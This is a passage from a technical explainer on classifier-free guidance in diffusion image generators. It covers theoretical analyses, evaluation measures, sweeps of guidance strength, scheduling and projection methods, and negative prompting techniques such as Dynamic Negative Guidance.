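The term with μ_c − μᵤ does not depend on x. It shifts every sample roughly towards the class mean and past it, and it is the only term in the example with equal widths. The other term depends on where the sample is. Along directions where the class varies more than the data as a whole, it pushes the sample further from the class mean, which amplifies features particular to the class. Along directions where the data as a whole vary more, it pulls the sample towards the class mean, which suppresses features common to all the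 data. In the example with a common centre, suppression is the only effect.

Exchanging the variances in that case gives an example of amplification. The conditional distribution now has variance 2 and the reference has variance 1. At γ = 3, the deterministic sampler produces a variance of 8, but the tilted density does not exist, because its formula grows without limit away from zero and cannot be normalised. This can happen when a simpler model stands in for the reference, but not with an exact reference that includes the class as a fixed share of its data, since that reference is at least as wide in the tails as the conditional distribution.

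According to Li and colleagues, unguided conditional samples need this emphasis because they are not specific enough. Given the same starting noise, a trained model produced images with similar layouts for different class labels. Pairs of classes were also more alike in the generated images than in the training images, as measured by FID. Guidance moved the classes apart. If the conditional model were exact, its unguided samples would already have the right class differences, and guidance could only distort them.

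The linear account is most accurate early in generation, when noise is high. Linear denoisers closely matched a trained network between σ = 80 and about σ = 4, and linear guidance had effects similar to those of real guidance at high and moderate noise. At lower noise, the two diverged. Since recognisable detail forms at low noise, the account explains changes in layout and broad colour better than changes in texture.

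### A varied class with a simpler reference

One Gaussian per condition cannot represent a class with distinct kinds of example, such as dogs that face left and dogs that face right. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore describe the conditional distribution as a mixture of several Gaussians, and the reference as a single Gaussian. An exact reference would be more varied than any single class, but they deliberately use a simpler one because real unconditional networks are weaker models than conditional ones, as the work on autoguidance showed.

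The model also requires all the Gaussians to share one covariance and the centres of the mixture to be equally far from the mean of the reference, with distance measured relative to that covariance. In suitable coordinates, the reference then contributes no motion, and guidance multiplies each movement of the conditional sampler by γ.

A sampler with movements γ times as large would draw from a stretched mixture if its starting noise also had γ times the usual variance. In that mixture, each centre is γ times as far from the reference mean and each component has γ times the variance. But the sampler starts from ordinary noise, so it produces too few outcomes that require unusually large starting values and too many near the outcome reached from zero noise. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the result as magnified features combined with partial mode collapse, where a mode is a distinct kind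 of output.

With a single component, the theory reproduces the equal-width example. Stretching N(2, 1) by γ = 3 gives N(6, 3), which narrows to N(6, 1) because large starting values are rare.

When the conditional distribution has two Gaussian components, the sampler's output is no longer a mixture of Gaussians. If the conditional distribution has clusters of variance 1 at −3 and +3 and the reference is N(0, 1), the tilted distribution at γ = 3 consists almost exactly of clusters of variance 1 at −9 and +9. By Pfrommer and colleagues' closed formula, the positive samples from the deterministic sampler have a median of about 8.1, and the middle 68% of them lie between 6.7 and 9.4. The sampler magnifies the feature nearly threefold, but its cluster is wider than the tilted one and skewed towards zero, because a run whose initial noise is zero ends at zero.

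Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the reweighting around the zero-noise sample is never narrower than a Gaussian with the shared covariance, no matter how large γ is. Strong guidance can therefore make one kind of image much more common without eliminating the others.

They looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and class-conditional models that they trained on ImageNet. They grouped the samples for each condition into clusters and projected the samples onto the line from the unconditional mean to each cluster's mean at γ = 12. Samples moved along this line as guidance increased, but showed no net movement along random directions. Some movement along the line was guaranteed, because the line is defined using strongly guided samples. The clusters also became skewed inwards at high γ, as the theory predicts, and this is better evidence.

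In the most direct test, Pfrommer and colleagues used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated images from 512 starting noises at each γ and sorted them with a vision-language model. The kind that matched the zero-noise image became more common as γ rose, but the other kind still appeared even at high γ.

The zero-noise image is harder to obtain in practice than in theory. Networks are not trained on all-zero inputs at that stage, and for some prompts they produced an image full of artefacts. Pfrommer and colleagues instead removed the coarse patterns from ordinary noise and kept the fine ones. The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of collapse and its incompleteness, but do not test the numerical formula.

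### When guidance returns the ordinary conditional distribution

Guidance changes the output in all these results, often drastically. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which it changes almost nothing. The paper considers two equally common classes in d dimensions, each a round Gaussian of variance 1. Their centres are at m and −m, where m has length √d, so the classes move further apart as d grows. The reference is the exact mixture of the two.

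Guidance acts only on the component along m. As with the data at −1 and +1, it pushes the sample towards the requested class at high noise and fades once the sample's class is settled. The features of the individual sample form after this point, without guidance. The random sampler also gradually erases the effect of the earlier push. In the limit of large d, guidance at any fixed γ yields the ordinary conditional distribution.

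At finite d, some of the overshoot remains. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relative overshoot of the mean is of order 1/√d and that some variance is lost. In its simulations, the spread along m fell from 1.00 to 0.83 at γ = 21 with d = 5, but stayed at 1.00 with d = 200.

The result depends more on separation than on dimension. The motion along m depends on m only through its length, and the other coordinates behave as if there were no guidance. Adding irrelevant coordinates to two classes that remain close together would therefore not reduce the overshoot. Bradley and Nakkiran's clusters at −3 and +3 correspond to d = 9, where the theory predicts a visible displacement.

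The derivation also relies on the random sampler. Guidance stops acting when σ is around √d, and by then it may have shifted the sample along m by a similar amount. During the remaining denoising, the random sampler shrinks this shift by a factor of about d, to roughly 1/√d. The deterministic sampler shrinks it only by a factor of about √d, which leaves a shift comparable to the width of the class, however far apart the classes are. This remaining shift is negligible compared with the distance between classes, but it can noticeably change which members of the class appear.

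The effect of guidance also depends on a class's position among the others. Muthu Chidambaram and colleagues proved in 2024 that, with two classes in one dimension, strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of the requested class. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in high dimensions and concludes that this happens only to "surface" classes, those on the outside of the arrangement. Two classes on a line are both surface classes. The three-cluster test by Bradley and Nakkiran is consistent with this conclusion, since the deterministic sampler's output was symmetric for the middle cluster and lopsided for the outer ones.

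### Why the accounts disagree

The analyses differ mainly in what they take the reference to be:

| Analysis | Conditional and reference | Sampler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Nakkiran | Any pair | Random | Conditional steps alternating with steps towards a sharper tilt |
| Jiang and Ma | Any pair | Deterministic | Tilted distribution with a penalty for score disagreement |
| Li and colleagues | One Gaussian each, with different covariances | Deterministic | Shifted mean, some directions amplified and others suppressed |
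| Pfrommer and colleagues | Mixture against one Gaussian, with a shared covariance | Deterministic | Features magnified by γ, samples drawn towards one outcome |
| Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues | One class against the exact mixture of well-separated classes | Random | Nearly the conditional distribution |

As the last two rows show, whether guidance stops once a sample has clearly entered the requested class depends on the reference. If the reference contains an accurate copy of that class, the two models then make the same prediction and guidance stops. If it is a coarse summary of all the data, the predictions still differ at the end of sampling, and the features keep growing. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues measured the score difference in several image generators and found that it rises and then falls during sampling, as their theory predicts. The fall is consistent with guidance fading,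 but does not show that it fades early enough to leave the output undistorted. In practice, guided images are visibly less varied, so real generators must violate at least one of the theory's assumptions.

Pfrommer and colleagues use the more realistic reference for current networks, because those networks produce poor unconditional samples. Their assumption of a shared covariance is less realistic, as they acknowledge, and it rules out the shrinkage in the example with a common centre. The linear analysis allows for that shrinkage but doesn't include distinct kinds of image within a class. Jiang and Ma's formula accounts for both, but it contains an integral that must be evaluated separately for each outcome.

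The exact formulas leave out network error, which limits how well they can explain why guidance helps. With exact scores, conditional sampling without guidance already reproduces the data distribution. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues state that their theory does not explain the practical benefit, and they suspect that it comes from imperfect scores. Bradley and Nakkiran suggest that people may prefer the distorted distribution to the true one, or that guidance may keep samples in regions where the network is more accurate.

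They illustrated the second with a one-dimensional mixture in which one narrow cluster held almost half of the probability. A small network learned the scores well near this cluster and badly elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed from an exact sampler's in the sparse regions. At γ = 3 both samplers concentrated on the main cluster and the difference shrank, though the rarer clusters lost most of their samples. If such errors are the main reason for using guidance, better networks should need less of it. Pfrommer and colleagues similarly predict that the benefit of classifier-free guidance may decline as the reference gets better at unconditional generation.

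## Choosing how strongly to guide

Because trained networks are imperfect, some guidance usually improves their images, but the distortion grows with γ. No formula gives the best γ for a real generator, so developers produce images at several strengths and measure the gains and losses at each. The best γ depends heavily on the measure they choose.

### What the measures capture

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
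|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | Distance between Gaussians fitted to the features of real and generated images | Whether a poor value comes from bad images or missing variety |
| Inception Score | High if a classifier recognises each image confidently and the batch covers many classes | Variety within a class |
| Precision | Share of generated images that lie close to real ones | Kinds of image that never appear |
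| Recall | Share of real images that lie close to generated ones | The quality of individual images |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different images in a batch | Whether the differences are meaningful |
| CLIP score | Similarity between image and prompt | Variety, and much of image quality |
| Preference scores (HPS v2, PickScore, ImageReward) | A model's prediction of which image people would choose | Variety, and faults that the training data did not penalise |

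For a single feature, FID is (μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)², where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the real images and μ′ and s′ are those of the generated ones. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a batch with the right mean but half the spread has an FID of 0.25, and so does a batch with the right spread but a mean of 0.5. Because FID doesn't distinguish these two errors, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) uses it to measure overall quality and uses recall to measure diversity. FID also tends to be higher for small samples, so values from different papers are often not comparable.

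The Vendi score is easiest to interpret in extreme cases. Sixteen identical images score 1, sixteen entirely different ones score 16, and four equal groups of identical images score 4. If fifteen images are identical and one is entirely different, the score is 1.26. Losing the different image therefore barely changes the score, even if it is the one the user cares about.

Preference scores are biased towards strong guidance. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated "An astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. The HPS v2 score rose from 31.5 to 32.6, although image quality began to degrade. Over a larger set of prompts, most of the scores tested kept rising up to γ = 20. The paper's explanation is that people like vivid colours, so models trained on their choices reward saturation. Other biases can add to this one. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward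 Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference models rated attractive faces higher despite visible artefacts.

### What sweeps of γ show

The sweep by Ho and Salimans in 2022 is the classic example. They generated 50,000 ImageNet images at each strength:

| γ | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
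| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best at weak guidance, while the Inception Score is still rising at γ = 5. Stronger guidance makes images of a class easier to recognise, which raises the Inception Score, but it also makes them more alike, which worsens FID. At 64 × 64 pixels, even γ = 1.3 gives a worse FID than no guidance.

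The best strength also depends on the model and the data. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) tested three sizes of one ImageNet model at γ from 1 to 3. FID was best at γ = 3.0 for the smallest model, 2.3 for the middle one and 2.2 for the largest. The smallest model's optimum may be higher, because 3.0 was the highest value tested. On CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap little, Zhao and Schwing found that FID rose from 1.85 at γ = 1 to 5.10 at γ = 1.75 and 16.34 at γ = 4. They then trained a second model to move finished samples towards similar real images, which lowered FID at γ = 4 to 7.49 but slightly worsened it at γ = 1.75.

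Text-to-image models generally need stronger guidance. Jiang and Ma tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 captions of photographs, with eight sampling steps. They measured the Vendi score on batches of 16 images per prompt:

| γ | CLIP | ImageReward | FID | Saturation | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 74.4 | 0.21 | 6.54 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 67.7 | 0.26 | 5.40 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 68.7 | 0.32 | 5.18 |
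| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 71.6 | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 82.3 | 0.47 | 5.67 |

Most of the gain in prompt matching and most of the loss of diversity occur between γ = 3 and γ = 7. Jiang and Ma attribute the rise in the Vendi score after γ = 11 to distorted colours and broken structures, which make images differ without adding meaningful variety. The real photographs have a CLIP score of 30.57, lower than that of the generated images at γ = 7, so a higher CLIP score does not always mean that an image depicts its caption more faithfully.

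Selecting among several generated images can also improve the match to the prompt, without stronger guidance. Wang, Tang and Chang (2025) tested this in *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* using GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.415 at γ = 5 and 0.432 at γ = 9. When they generated 20 images per prompt at γ = 5 and kept the four for which the conditional and unconditional predictions had differed most during sampling, the score rose to 0.451. Selection takes extra computation, although stopping the weaker candidates early saves part of it. Like stronger guidance, it also narrows the range of outputs.

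### Signs of too much and too little guidance

Saturated colour is the most visible sign of excessive guidance. In the sweep above, average saturation rises above that of real photographs (0.33) between γ = 11 and γ = 15. But quality can decline before saturation reaches that level. On Stable Diffusion XL, FID worsened from 73 to 92 between γ = 7 and γ = 19 while saturation was still below 0.33. Jiang and Ma also describe flat bands of colour, washed-out textures and less coherent outlines.

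Repeated compositions are harder to notice because they show up only when you compare several images of the same prompt. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes images converging on a few "templates" per prompt as γ rises. Rarer variants can disappear at the same time. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026), "Van Gogh painting" repeatedly produced the same well-known picture, and a crystal cave was always blue. Ho and Salimans warned that this loss of variety matters most where part of the data is already underrepresented.

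With too little guidance, images tend to be varied but blurry, inconsistent and lacking in detail. Objects may have misplaced parts, or the picture may not match the prompt. These faults can raise a feature-based diversity score, so a high Vendi score at low γ should be checked by looking at the images.

### Guiding only at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept γ constant between two noise levels and set it to 1 elsewhere:

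γ(σ) = γ if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

A one-dimensional example illustrates the reason for limiting guidance to intermediate noise levels. The conditional distribution has two clusters, and the denoisers are exact. With γ = 6 at every noise level, guidance at high noise pushed samples far outside the data, and one cluster almost vanished. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both clusters. Switching it off at low noise changed little and avoided computing the unconditional prediction there.

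On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, their largest model had a best FID of 1.81 with constant guidance (γ = 1.2) and reached 1.40 with guidance in only six of 32 steps (γ = 2.0). On the smaller generator that reached 1.34 with autoguidance, limiting guidance to an interval improved FID from 2.23 to 1.68 without a second model. Precision hardly changed while recall rose, so most of the improvement came from recovered diversity.

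The best interval depends on the measure and the model. With a version of FID based on features from DINOv2, a newer image network, the best results came from guiding at higher noise levels with γ = 2.9. For Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval by eye and guided half of the steps at γ = 16, which made generation over 20% faster. Extending the interval to higher noise simplified the layout and saturated the colours, while setting its upper limit too low made the scene needlessly complicated.

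In Jiang and Ma's tests with eight steps, guiding only within an interval gave worse FID than constant guidance at γ = 7 and above. They used one fixed interval and raised the strength inside it to keep the average over time the same, so a nominal γ of 23 became almost 38 inside the interval. The result shows that a badly chosen interval can do harm, but it does not contradict the gains from a tuned one.

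### Projecting the update

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, changed the direction of guidance instead of its timing. They call the method adaptive projected guidance (APG). Let D_c and D_u be the conditional and unconditional estimates of the clean image. Ordinary guidance gives

D_c + (γ − 1)Δ, where Δ = D_c − D_u

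APG splits Δ into parts parallel and perpendicular to D_c, then shrinks or removes the parallel part. For example, a two-pixel image with 0 as mid-grey might have D_c = (2, 0) and Δ = (1, 1), so the parallel part is (1, 0). At γ = 5, ordinary guidance gives (6, 4), while the perpendicular part alone gives (2, 4). Adding the parallel part moves existing values further from grey, which increases contrast and saturation. APG also limits the size of the update and uses reverse momentum to counteract the direction of earlier updates.

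In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), the parallel part of the autoguidance update was 50% to 60% as long as the whole update. Projection allowed stronger guidance, but images still became oversaturated at a strength between 2.5 and 3, compared with about 2 without projection. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) combined projection with separate treatment of coarse and fine image patterns, and reported more realistic colours and fewer artefacts.

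APG does poorly on some preference scores. *Guidance Matters* compared it with ordinary guidance at γ = 5.5 on Stable Diffusion XL, using 3,200 prompts. APG had the higher HPS v2 score for only 18% of the prompts, but the two methods were about level on CLIP and on a predictor that rates the image without the prompt. This fits the paper's explanation that HPS v2 penalises APG's less saturated colours, though a human comparison would be a better test.

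### CFG++ and the Distribution-Guided schedule

In each deterministic step, ordinary guidance uses the guided noise estimate both to estimate the clean image and to add noise back. CFG++ uses the guided estimate only for the clean image, with a scale λ between 0 and 1, and adds back the unconditional noise estimate instead. This is meant to keep the sample in regions where the network is reliable.

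Suppose that a step lowers the noise from σ to σ′ and the data are not scaled down. Substituting the two noise estimates into the step shows that CFG++ gives the same result as ordinary guidance with

γ = λσ/(σ − σ′)

In a deterministic sampler, CFG++ is equivalent to CFG with a schedule for γ. With λ = 0.6, γ is 6 for a step that removes 10% of the noise and 1.2 for a step that removes half of it. A small λ can therefore correspond to strong guidance, and the strength depends on the number of steps.

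*Guidance Matters* tested how much of the advantage of methods such as CFG++ comes from guidance strength alone. The paper projected each method's steps onto the plain guidance direction, averaged the equivalent γ over the steps, and compared the method with plain guidance at that strength. Averaged over five scores, CFG++ won 61% of comparisons against plain guidance at γ = 5.5, but only 53% at its equivalent γ of about 9. The remaining advantage presumably comes from how CFG++ distributes guidance over the steps. The paper also tested its own method, which blanks random words of the prompt to make a weak reference. That method's win rate on HPS v2 fell from 67% to 47% when plain guidance was set to the equivalent strength.

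Jiang and Ma's formula for the sampler's output weights each moment by the rate β(t) at which noise enters, which in a common schedule rises from 0.1 to 20. Constant γ thus gives the noisiest steps far more weight than the others. Their Distribution-Guided schedule is

γ(t) = 1 + C(γ̄ − 1) · aₜσₜ²/β(t)

where γ̄ is the nominal strength and C makes the average of γ(t) equal to γ̄. Dividing by β(t) balances the contributions over time. The factor aₜ favours moments when more of the image remains, and σₜ² reduces guidance at very low noise, where errors in the score are large. With the common schedule and γ̄ = 7, γ(t) peaks at about 16, roughly a fifth of the way from image to noise, and is below 2 in the noisiest fifth.

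At γ̄ = 23 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 32 steps, the results were:

| Schedule | CLIP | ImageReward | FID | Saturation | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 31.58 | 0.29 | 72.8 | 0.45 | 4.45 |
| Fixed interval | 31.45 | 0.19 | 75.4 | 0.40 | 5.19 |
| Distribution-Guided | 31.64 | 0.34 | 70.0 | 0.36 | 4.72 |

At γ = 23, the new schedule beats constant guidance on every measure, although most users would choose a lower strength. At this strength, it also reaches an ImageReward of 0.2 in 12 steps instead of 18.

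The advantage is much less clear at moderate strength, where it depends on which fidelity measure is matched. With eight steps, the Distribution-Guided schedule at γ̄ = 11 has almost the same CLIP score as constant guidance at γ = 7, but slightly less diversity, with a Vendi score of 5.34 against 5.40. If we instead match ImageReward, by comparing both at a guidance strength of 7, the new schedule has more diversity, with a Vendi score of 5.71 against 5.40.

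### Choosing the starting noise

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi leave the guided steps alone and change where they begin. Their method, Diversity-inducing Initialization (DivIn), measures how far apart the conditional and unconditional estimates of the clean image are at the starting noise x:

U(x) = ‖x̂₀(x, c) − x̂₀(x)‖

DivIn favours starting points with small U, where guidance pulls less strongly towards a dominant kind of image. The target density is the usual Gaussian multiplied by e^(−τU(x)), where τ sets the preference for small U. One step of Langevin dynamics moves the noise towards this target:

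x ← x − η(τ∇U(x) + x) + √(2η) · fresh noise

The term with x keeps the starting point at a normal distance from zero, and the fresh noise stops the starting points from gathering in one place. Removing the fresh noise lowered recall on ImageNet prompts from 0.569 to 0.541.

Plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a recall of 0.503. DivIn also raised the model's Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69, out of a maximum of 10. It lowered precision from 0.833 to 0.825 and took about 3% more time. With τ = 0, recall was 0.500, so the gain in recall comes from the preference for small U rather than from redrawing the noise. The effect was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the Vendi score for four images rose from 1.80 to 1.86.

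Li, Liu and Kawaguchi also report a correlation of −0.4 between U and diversity across 1,000 prompts. This is weaker, less direct evidence than the experiments that change the noise for the same prompts, because a very specific prompt may both produce a large U and allow little variety.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

A method does not improve the trade-off merely by giving more diversity at the same nominal γ, since lowering γ does that too. The earlier example of two Gaussians with a common centre makes this plain. With any schedule γ(v), the deterministic sampler produces a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance

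exp(−∫ (γ(v) − 1)/((1 + v)(2 + v)) dv)

Guiding at γ = 3 only where the noise variance v is below 1 gives 0.56 instead of 0.25, but constant guidance at γ = 1.83 gives the same distribution. Varying the guidance strength over time has no advantage here, because the results of all schedules lie on the same curve.

The timing of guidance can matter when the distribution contains several kinds of outcome, because the sampler settles on one of them at high noise. In Jiang and Ma's circle test at γ = 9, the rarest favoured point appeared 0.10 times as often as the most common one under constant guidance, and 0.81 times as often under a time-dependent schedule with the same average. Most of the imbalance under constant guidance therefore came from the schedule.

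Results on images also suggest that part of the loss is avoidable. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues varied γ from 1 to 4, interval guidance gave higher recall than constant guidance at similar precision. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi found that adding DivIn to existing methods increased diversity at equal quality. But the gains from the two methods overlap, since adding DivIn to interval guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised recall only from 0.564 to 0.576, and average FID worsened from 15.5 to 15.9. *SPARKE* (2025) adds a guidance term that rewards variety among images for similar prompts, and reports that this preserved diversity at high γ with acceptable quality.

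Some of the harm that strong guidance appears to do comes from using too few steps. With constant guidance at γ = 23, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of −0.33 with eight steps and +0.29 with 32.

None of these methods removes the trade-off. With the Distribution-Guided schedule, the Vendi score still fell from 6.81 at γ̄ = 3 to 5.17 at γ̄ = 19. Raising τ in DivIn to 1 increased recall to 0.607 but cut precision to 0.807. Constant guidance loses more diversity than necessary, but some loss is unavoidable under any schedule because favouring more typical images excludes some valid ones.

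### How to run a sweep

1. **Fix everything except γ.** Use the same model, prompts, starting noises, sampler, number of steps and image count throughout. Convert the software's scale to γ first.

2. **Start at γ = 1 and go past the optimum.** A coarse grid is enough at first, with finer spacing around the best region. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend the range.

3. **Plot diversity against fidelity, with γ marked along the curve.** Recall against precision suits a model with a reference set of real images. For text prompts, plot the Vendi score against the CLIP score, and show saturation alongside. Compare methods at equal fidelity, not at equal nominal γ, and repeat with new starting noises to see how much the curve moves by chance.

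4. **Count the variants that matter.** If a variant should make up 10% of the images, a batch of 16 will miss it 19% of the time even when nothing is wrong. A batch of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time.

5. **Tune an interval one end at a time.** Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set σ_lo to zero, find the best σ_hi, and then raise σ_lo. They suggest 5,000 images instead of 50,000 for a first pass. In their tests, halving or doubling the number of steps left the best interval unchanged.

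6. **Stop when further gains in fidelity are no larger than the variation between repeats, or earlier if a required variant is disappearing.** In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 sweep above, going from γ = 7 to γ = 11 adds only 0.09 to the CLIP score while saturation rises and diversity falls, so 7 is a reasonable choice unless the small gain in ImageReward matters more.

7. **Check the choice on new prompts, by eye and with a measure that did not guide it.** One γ may not suit every prompt. *Prompt-aware classifier free guidance for diffusion models* (2025) chooses a strength for each prompt, and found that relying on only two measures to train that choice gave worse results than combining four.

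## Telling the model what to leave out

Image generators handle words like "without" and "not" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion almost always produces a mustache when asked for a gentleman without one. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) notes that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than just asking for a scientist. The text encoder registers the noun but often misses the negation. Users therefore list what they don't want in a separate text, the negative prompt, and the sampler pushes the image away from it.

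### The standard negative prompt

Most software puts the negative prompt in the place of the empty prompt. If c is the wanted text and n the unwanted one, the guided noise prediction becomes

ε̃ = ε(x, n) + γ[ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

The prediction for n is now both the starting point and what the sampler moves away from. At γ = 1 these two roles cancel, leaving ε(x, c), so the negative prompt has no effect. Above 1, the repulsion has weight γ − 1, so the user can't strengthen it without also strengthening the pull towards the wanted prompt.

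The double role causes trouble when c and n lead to similar predictions. The bracket then shrinks towards zero, leaving mostly ε(x, n), the prediction for what the user wanted to exclude. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. They measured the distance between the two predictions during sampling and found that it was below 1.0 in 39% of cases for prompts from a safety test, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts.

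Their remedy starts from the unconditional prediction instead:

ε̃ = ε(x) + γ[ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

Suppose that, for one pixel, the unconditional prediction is 0 and the predictions for c and n are both 1. The standard rule gives 1 at every γ, while the new rule gives 0. Liu and colleagues had already used this form to combine prompts, and Jain and colleagues adopted it as a safeguard. Their full method, TraSCE, also adjusts the noisy image when the predictions for c and n are close, to bring them even closer. This deliberately cancels the bracket, leaving the sampler with the unconditional prediction.

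The fallback uses an unconditional prediction, which ignores the user's prompt. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting images are less coherent or less specific. The unconditional model can also produce the unwanted content at its usual rate.

### How strong the push should be

Changing the starting point does not settle how hard to push. Suppose the user wants the model's ordinary images, minus those that show n. The target density is then proportional to

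p(x)[1 − p(n|x)]

where p(n|x) is the probability that image x shows the unwanted thing. An image that certainly shows it gets no weight, and one that certainly doesn't keeps all of its weight.

At a given noise level, write p for pₜ(n|x). The steering term is the gradient of log(1 − p), and the chain rule gives

∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p/(1 − p) = −[p/(1 − p)] ∇ log p

The last step uses ∇p = p∇ log p. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p is the difference between the score for n and the unconditional score, so the full guided score is

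∇ log pₜ(x) − [p/(1 − p)] · [∇ log pₜ(x|n) − ∇ log pₜ(x)]

The weight p/(1 − p) is the odds that the unwanted thing is present. With a constant weight, the same formula is a common form of negative prompting.

The data at −1 and +1 show the difference. Suppose the user wants to exclude +1, and the noise level is σ = 1:

| Probability p of +1 | Score difference | Constant weight | Resulting push | Odds p/(1 − p) | Resulting push |
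|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 99 | 1.98 |

With a constant weight, the push away from the unwanted value is strongest when that value is almost certainly absent and very weak when it is almost certainly present. With exact scores and a constant weight of 1, the deterministic sampler still sends about 18% of samples to +1 and the rest to −3, which does not occur in the data. Weighting by the odds sends every sample to −1. Koulischer and colleagues found the same contrast for a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, but they warn that real images are far more complex and note that negative prompts do work in practice.

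A constant weight λ overshoots because it corresponds to the density p(x)/p(n|x)^λ. If two images are equally common in the model's output, and one has a 1% probability of showing the unwanted thing while the other has a 0.01% probability, both are acceptable. At λ = 1, however, the formula makes the second image 100 times as likely as the first, whereas correct exclusion makes it only 1% more likely.

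Another advantage of weighting by the odds is that exclusion commutes with adding noise, unlike the tilt in ordinary guidance. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Removal Guidance* that adding noise to the exclusion target gives exactly pₜ(x)[1 − pₜ(n|x)]. So if the scores and odds are exact, the guided score is the true score of the noisy target at every noise level, and both the random and the deterministic sampler would draw from the right distribution.

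### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps and the model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word. For a picture of a woman, the word "glasses" matched her face within the first four steps when it was in the wanted prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately, so "glasses" in the negative prompt can't match the face until the face has begun to form.

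They then compared the strength of the response to the negative word with the strength of the response to the most closely related word in the wanted prompt. Across ten pairs of prompts, each with ten starting noises, the ratio peaked around step 5 for nouns and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives. After the peak, the response to a noun faded as the object disappeared. The odds would similarly rise as an object takes shape and fall once it is gone.

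Ban and colleagues think removal works by cancellation. In their account, the wanted prompt's prediction and the negative prompt's prediction both contain an emerging object in the same place, and subtracting the second from the first removes it. In one successful example, the negative prompt's prediction lined up with a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it did so only at step 8, when the plant's shape was nearly complete, and the subtraction changed little more than fine detail. These cases fit the explanation but are only illustrations.

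Applying a negative prompt too early can have the opposite effect. In one example, the ordinary image had no glasses, but using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced them. The explanation that Ban and colleagues offer has two parts:

- Subtracting a glasses-like pattern from an almost blank image leaves the outline of glasses in reverse. The prediction for the wanted prompt then gains a component in the direction of glasses. They measured this gain for five pairs of prompts.
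- Noise predictions change slowly from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%. If the user then removes the negative prompt, the component persists and nothing cancels it.

They also varied when the negative prompt began. Starting at the first step, it took about ten steps to remove the object. Starting at the sixth, it took about four, and starting after step 11, it generally failed. They then applied the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 and tested this window on captions from six datasets. The window removed the object less often than a negative prompt used throughout, but it preserved the rest of the picture better. According to GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about images, the object was removed in 54% of cases with the window and 63% with the prompt used throughout. Images made with the window were closer to the originals in 83% of comparisons.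 Human judges put the removal rates at 65% with the window and 80% without it, and found the window's images closer to the originals 88% of the time.

### Dynamic Negative Guidance

A fixed window cannot adapt to images in which the object appears early, late or not at all. As the image develops, Koulischer and colleagues' Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG) instead estimates the odds that it will contain the object, using predictions the sampler has already computed.

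At each step of the random sampler, the unconditional model and the model for n predict different means for the new noisy image. If the new image lands closer to the mean for n, the probability of n rises:

log p ← log p + (d_u² − d_n²)/(2s²)

Here d_u is the distance from the new image to the unconditional mean, d_n is its distance to the mean for n, and s² is the variance of the noise in that step. For example, if p = 0.01, d_u² = 5s² and d_n² = 3s², then log p rises by 1 and p becomes 0.027. If d_n² is 9s² instead, p falls to 0.0014. The next step uses the updated odds, multiplied by a strength λ₀.

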